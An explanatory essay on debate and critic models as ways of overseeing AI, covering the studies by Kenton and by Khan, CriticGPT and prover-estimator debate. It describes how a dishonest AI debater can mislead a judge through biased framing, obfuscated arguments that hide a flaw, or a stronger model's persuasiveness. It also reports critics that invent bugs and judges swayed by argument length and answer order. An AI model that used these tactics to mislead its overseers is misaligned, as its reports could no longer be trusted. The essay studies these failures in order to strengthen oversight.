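Labeling quotations as verified or unverified doesn't help if the judge ignores the labels. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. A stricter system would withhold any quotation that failed the check, though an exact-match rule would also block a genuine quotation with one mistyped word.

Designers of AI courtroom simulations also choose between telling agents to cite real sources and restricting what the agents' tools can cite. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that argue over labour law, points out that earlier simulated courts only told their agents to cite real sources. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a prosecutor agent and a defence agent must attach every fact to a passage in the case description, and a logic program then works out which laws apply.

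### When the judge can read the source

If an opponent helps mainly by supplying missing evidence, debate should help less when the judge already has that evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models of different strength as judges.

On every type of task, debate beat a single adviser assigned a random answer to argue for. Debate compared less favourably with giving the judge no help. When only the debaters could see an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

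On text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, such as mathematics and logic problems, GPT-3.5 did significantly better as a judge after a debate (p = 0.037). For Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference could be due to chance. Gemma 7B did worse, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, also did worse.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) interprets the earlier experiments the same way, suggesting that some of debate's gains come from finding evidence rather than from better checking. When checking a citation, a judge who can open the cited decision should read it before listening to two programs argue about what it says. Debate is more useful when the source is too long to read, as with thousands of pages of company records.

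These studies also compare debate with an unusually weak alternative, a single adviser that the researchers made defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI argued for the answer it had picked as correct. When a single adviser argued for a wrong answer, it usually persuaded the judge. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often in a debate, but they also rejected more right ones.

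Suppose, for illustration, that an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. With a single adviser, the judge accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. After debates, the judge accepts 68 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, but the judge accepts six fewer wrong answers. Debate would be worth having if accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

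The case of a single adviser matters because most people use AI this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge with one adviser.

### Can a weaker judge tell who is right?

More recent work suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the judge. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall could be chance (p = 0.068).

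A debater can mislead a judge without inventing anything. For each detective story in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story, and their instructions allowed them to interpret the evidence but not to make up facts. The researchers tested whether the way a debater argued could push the verdict towards one side. A quotation checker does not protect against this kind of persuasion, because every quoted fact may be real.

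AI judges also have simpler weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed. Order affected the human judges much less. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates from 88% to as much as 98%. If courts or companies use AI judges, they should at least run each debate in both orders.

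Debaters may also be unequal. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 AI debaters and rated them as chess players are rated. The expected share of wins for the stronger side is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is the difference in ratings. The best version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60, which gives GPT-4-Turbo about 76% of wins when each argues for the right answer half the time. If it won 90% of debates when it was right, it would have to win about 62% when it was wrong. The judge would then get most questions wrong whenever the weaker debater had the truth. The 90% is only an illustration, but it shows why a side with a better model could be dangerous in a real dispute.

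Using two copies of one model removes the difference in skill, as Michael and colleagues suggest, but the copies tend to make the same errors. A copy may also argue less convincingly when assigned to attack a claim it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models do better when they defend what they believe.

Debate also requires more model responses than asking one model once. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews studies in which several models discuss a question to improve their own answers, often without a separate judge. With the same number of model responses, discussion did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. Some models changed a correct answer to match the others.

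In one of the studies it reviews, every system had the same limit on reasoning. On questions that required combining several facts, a single call to one model did at least as well as five multi-agent designs. The multi-agent designs became competitive only when the source material was heavily corrupted. That exception may be relevant to a court faced with fabricated evidence, though corrupted text differs from a plausible fake.

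### Critics, and the errors they invent

A critic model lists the faults in an answer, as an opponent in a debate would, but has no rival answer to defend. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for computer code.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program only checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and suggested a safer test.

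To train the critic, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew whether a critique had found them. Raters who don't know where the faults are may reward a critique that merely sounds knowledgeable, which would teach the critic to make plausible accusations.

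CriticGPT caught more of the bugs planted in code than human contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes.

It also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people. These reports are fabrications in their own right, and can lead a programmer to break working code. Longer critiques found more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by having the model write 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

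quality score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and criticises five. If each criticised passage earns a bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, but if the bonus is 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The right bonus depends on whether a missed bug or a false alarm does more harm.

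Having a person edit the critique worked better than adjusting the bonus. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer imaginary bugs, but more than critiques people wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem in an answer, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious fault. Reviewers with no critique found comparable faults in only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison may overstate the critic's benefit if those reviewers worked on a general sample, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, reviewers who checked those would find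 serious faults in 6% of the total, the same share as reviewers found without it, but they would have to read only a quarter as many answers.

The other 76% of objections did not reveal a serious fault, so the critic also has to be checked. Another model could criticise the critique, and a third could criticise that. Debate continues this way until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

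### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate works only if the honest side can say which step of a false argument is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case with so many steps that neither side can locate the mistake, even though both know there is one.

In a standard example, Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, so both debaters know that her claim is false. Alice then splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. To know which of these claims is false, Bob has to find one of the two primes.

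With a small number such as 8,633, Bob could try one divisor after another until he reached 89, which goes into it 97 times. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor a 600-digit number on an ordinary computer, so Bob has to guess which range contains the smaller prime. If Alice splits each range he picks into ten, he has one chance in a thousand of still having the right range after three rounds. Otherwise he ends up challenging a true statement and loses.

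In this example the judge could run the quick test too. Most questions have no such test, so a long argument with a hidden flaw looks the same as a sound one. If the judge rules against every argument that is too long to check, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth is complicated.

Barnes and Christiano studied people debating counterintuitive physics questions. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their own debates, perhaps because a passage from the story could settle most questions. Invented citations are also poorly suited to obfuscation, because an opponent can look up each one separately. Checking 1,000 of them in a brief is tedious, but none of them is hidden. A dishonest expert could obfuscate much more easily in a financial model with 1,000 linked assumptions.

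One response is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest side with limited computing power can win even if the dishonest side has exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's reasoning may be far too long to write down in a form people can follow, even when the AI's own version is short.

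### Betting against a hidden flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together, instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

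Return to the ten claims about divisors, and suppose for simplicity that exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and gives no chance to all ten being true. Alice picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she makes

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

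Alice can't profit from the bet, and Bob has rejected her argument without knowing where it fails. If all ten claims were true and Alice could show it, she would gain 0.1 whichever claim she chose, and Bob would be penalized for his unjustified doubt. The real protocol increases the rewards each round, so that an honest prover's later gains outweigh any earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough probabilities without much more computing power than Alice, so on average he can beat a dishonest prover. An honest prover can also win, but only under two further assumptions.

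The first condition is that the AI knows the answer to every part of its own argument. The guarantee doesn't cover an AI that reached the right conclusion through a hunch it can't break down into parts.

The second is that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose every part has a 5% chance of being wrong. If an argument has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10, so the conclusion could have a 50% chance of being wrong. If the argument is instead that most studies of a drug show it works, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That makes ρ 4, so the conclusion has at most a 20% chance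 of being wrong.

An honest prover who has only unstable arguments loses, even if her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. This is a real drawback in law and mathematics, where a correct argument is often a long series of steps that must all be right.

The bounds also quickly become impractical as arguments gain levels or parts. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when it is 10, which is a very weak training signal. The bound on Bob's computation includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 128 for two parts and more than ten billion for ten, so the debaters would have to divide their arguments into only a few parts at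 a time.

The main theorem in the original 2025 version had an error caused by its definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrects it with a new definition. The theorem is still about idealised debaters, and it assumes that the human judge answers the final question correctly. If that question is whether a laboratory record is genuine, and the only copy comes from the side that may have invented it, the theorem does not help the judge decide.
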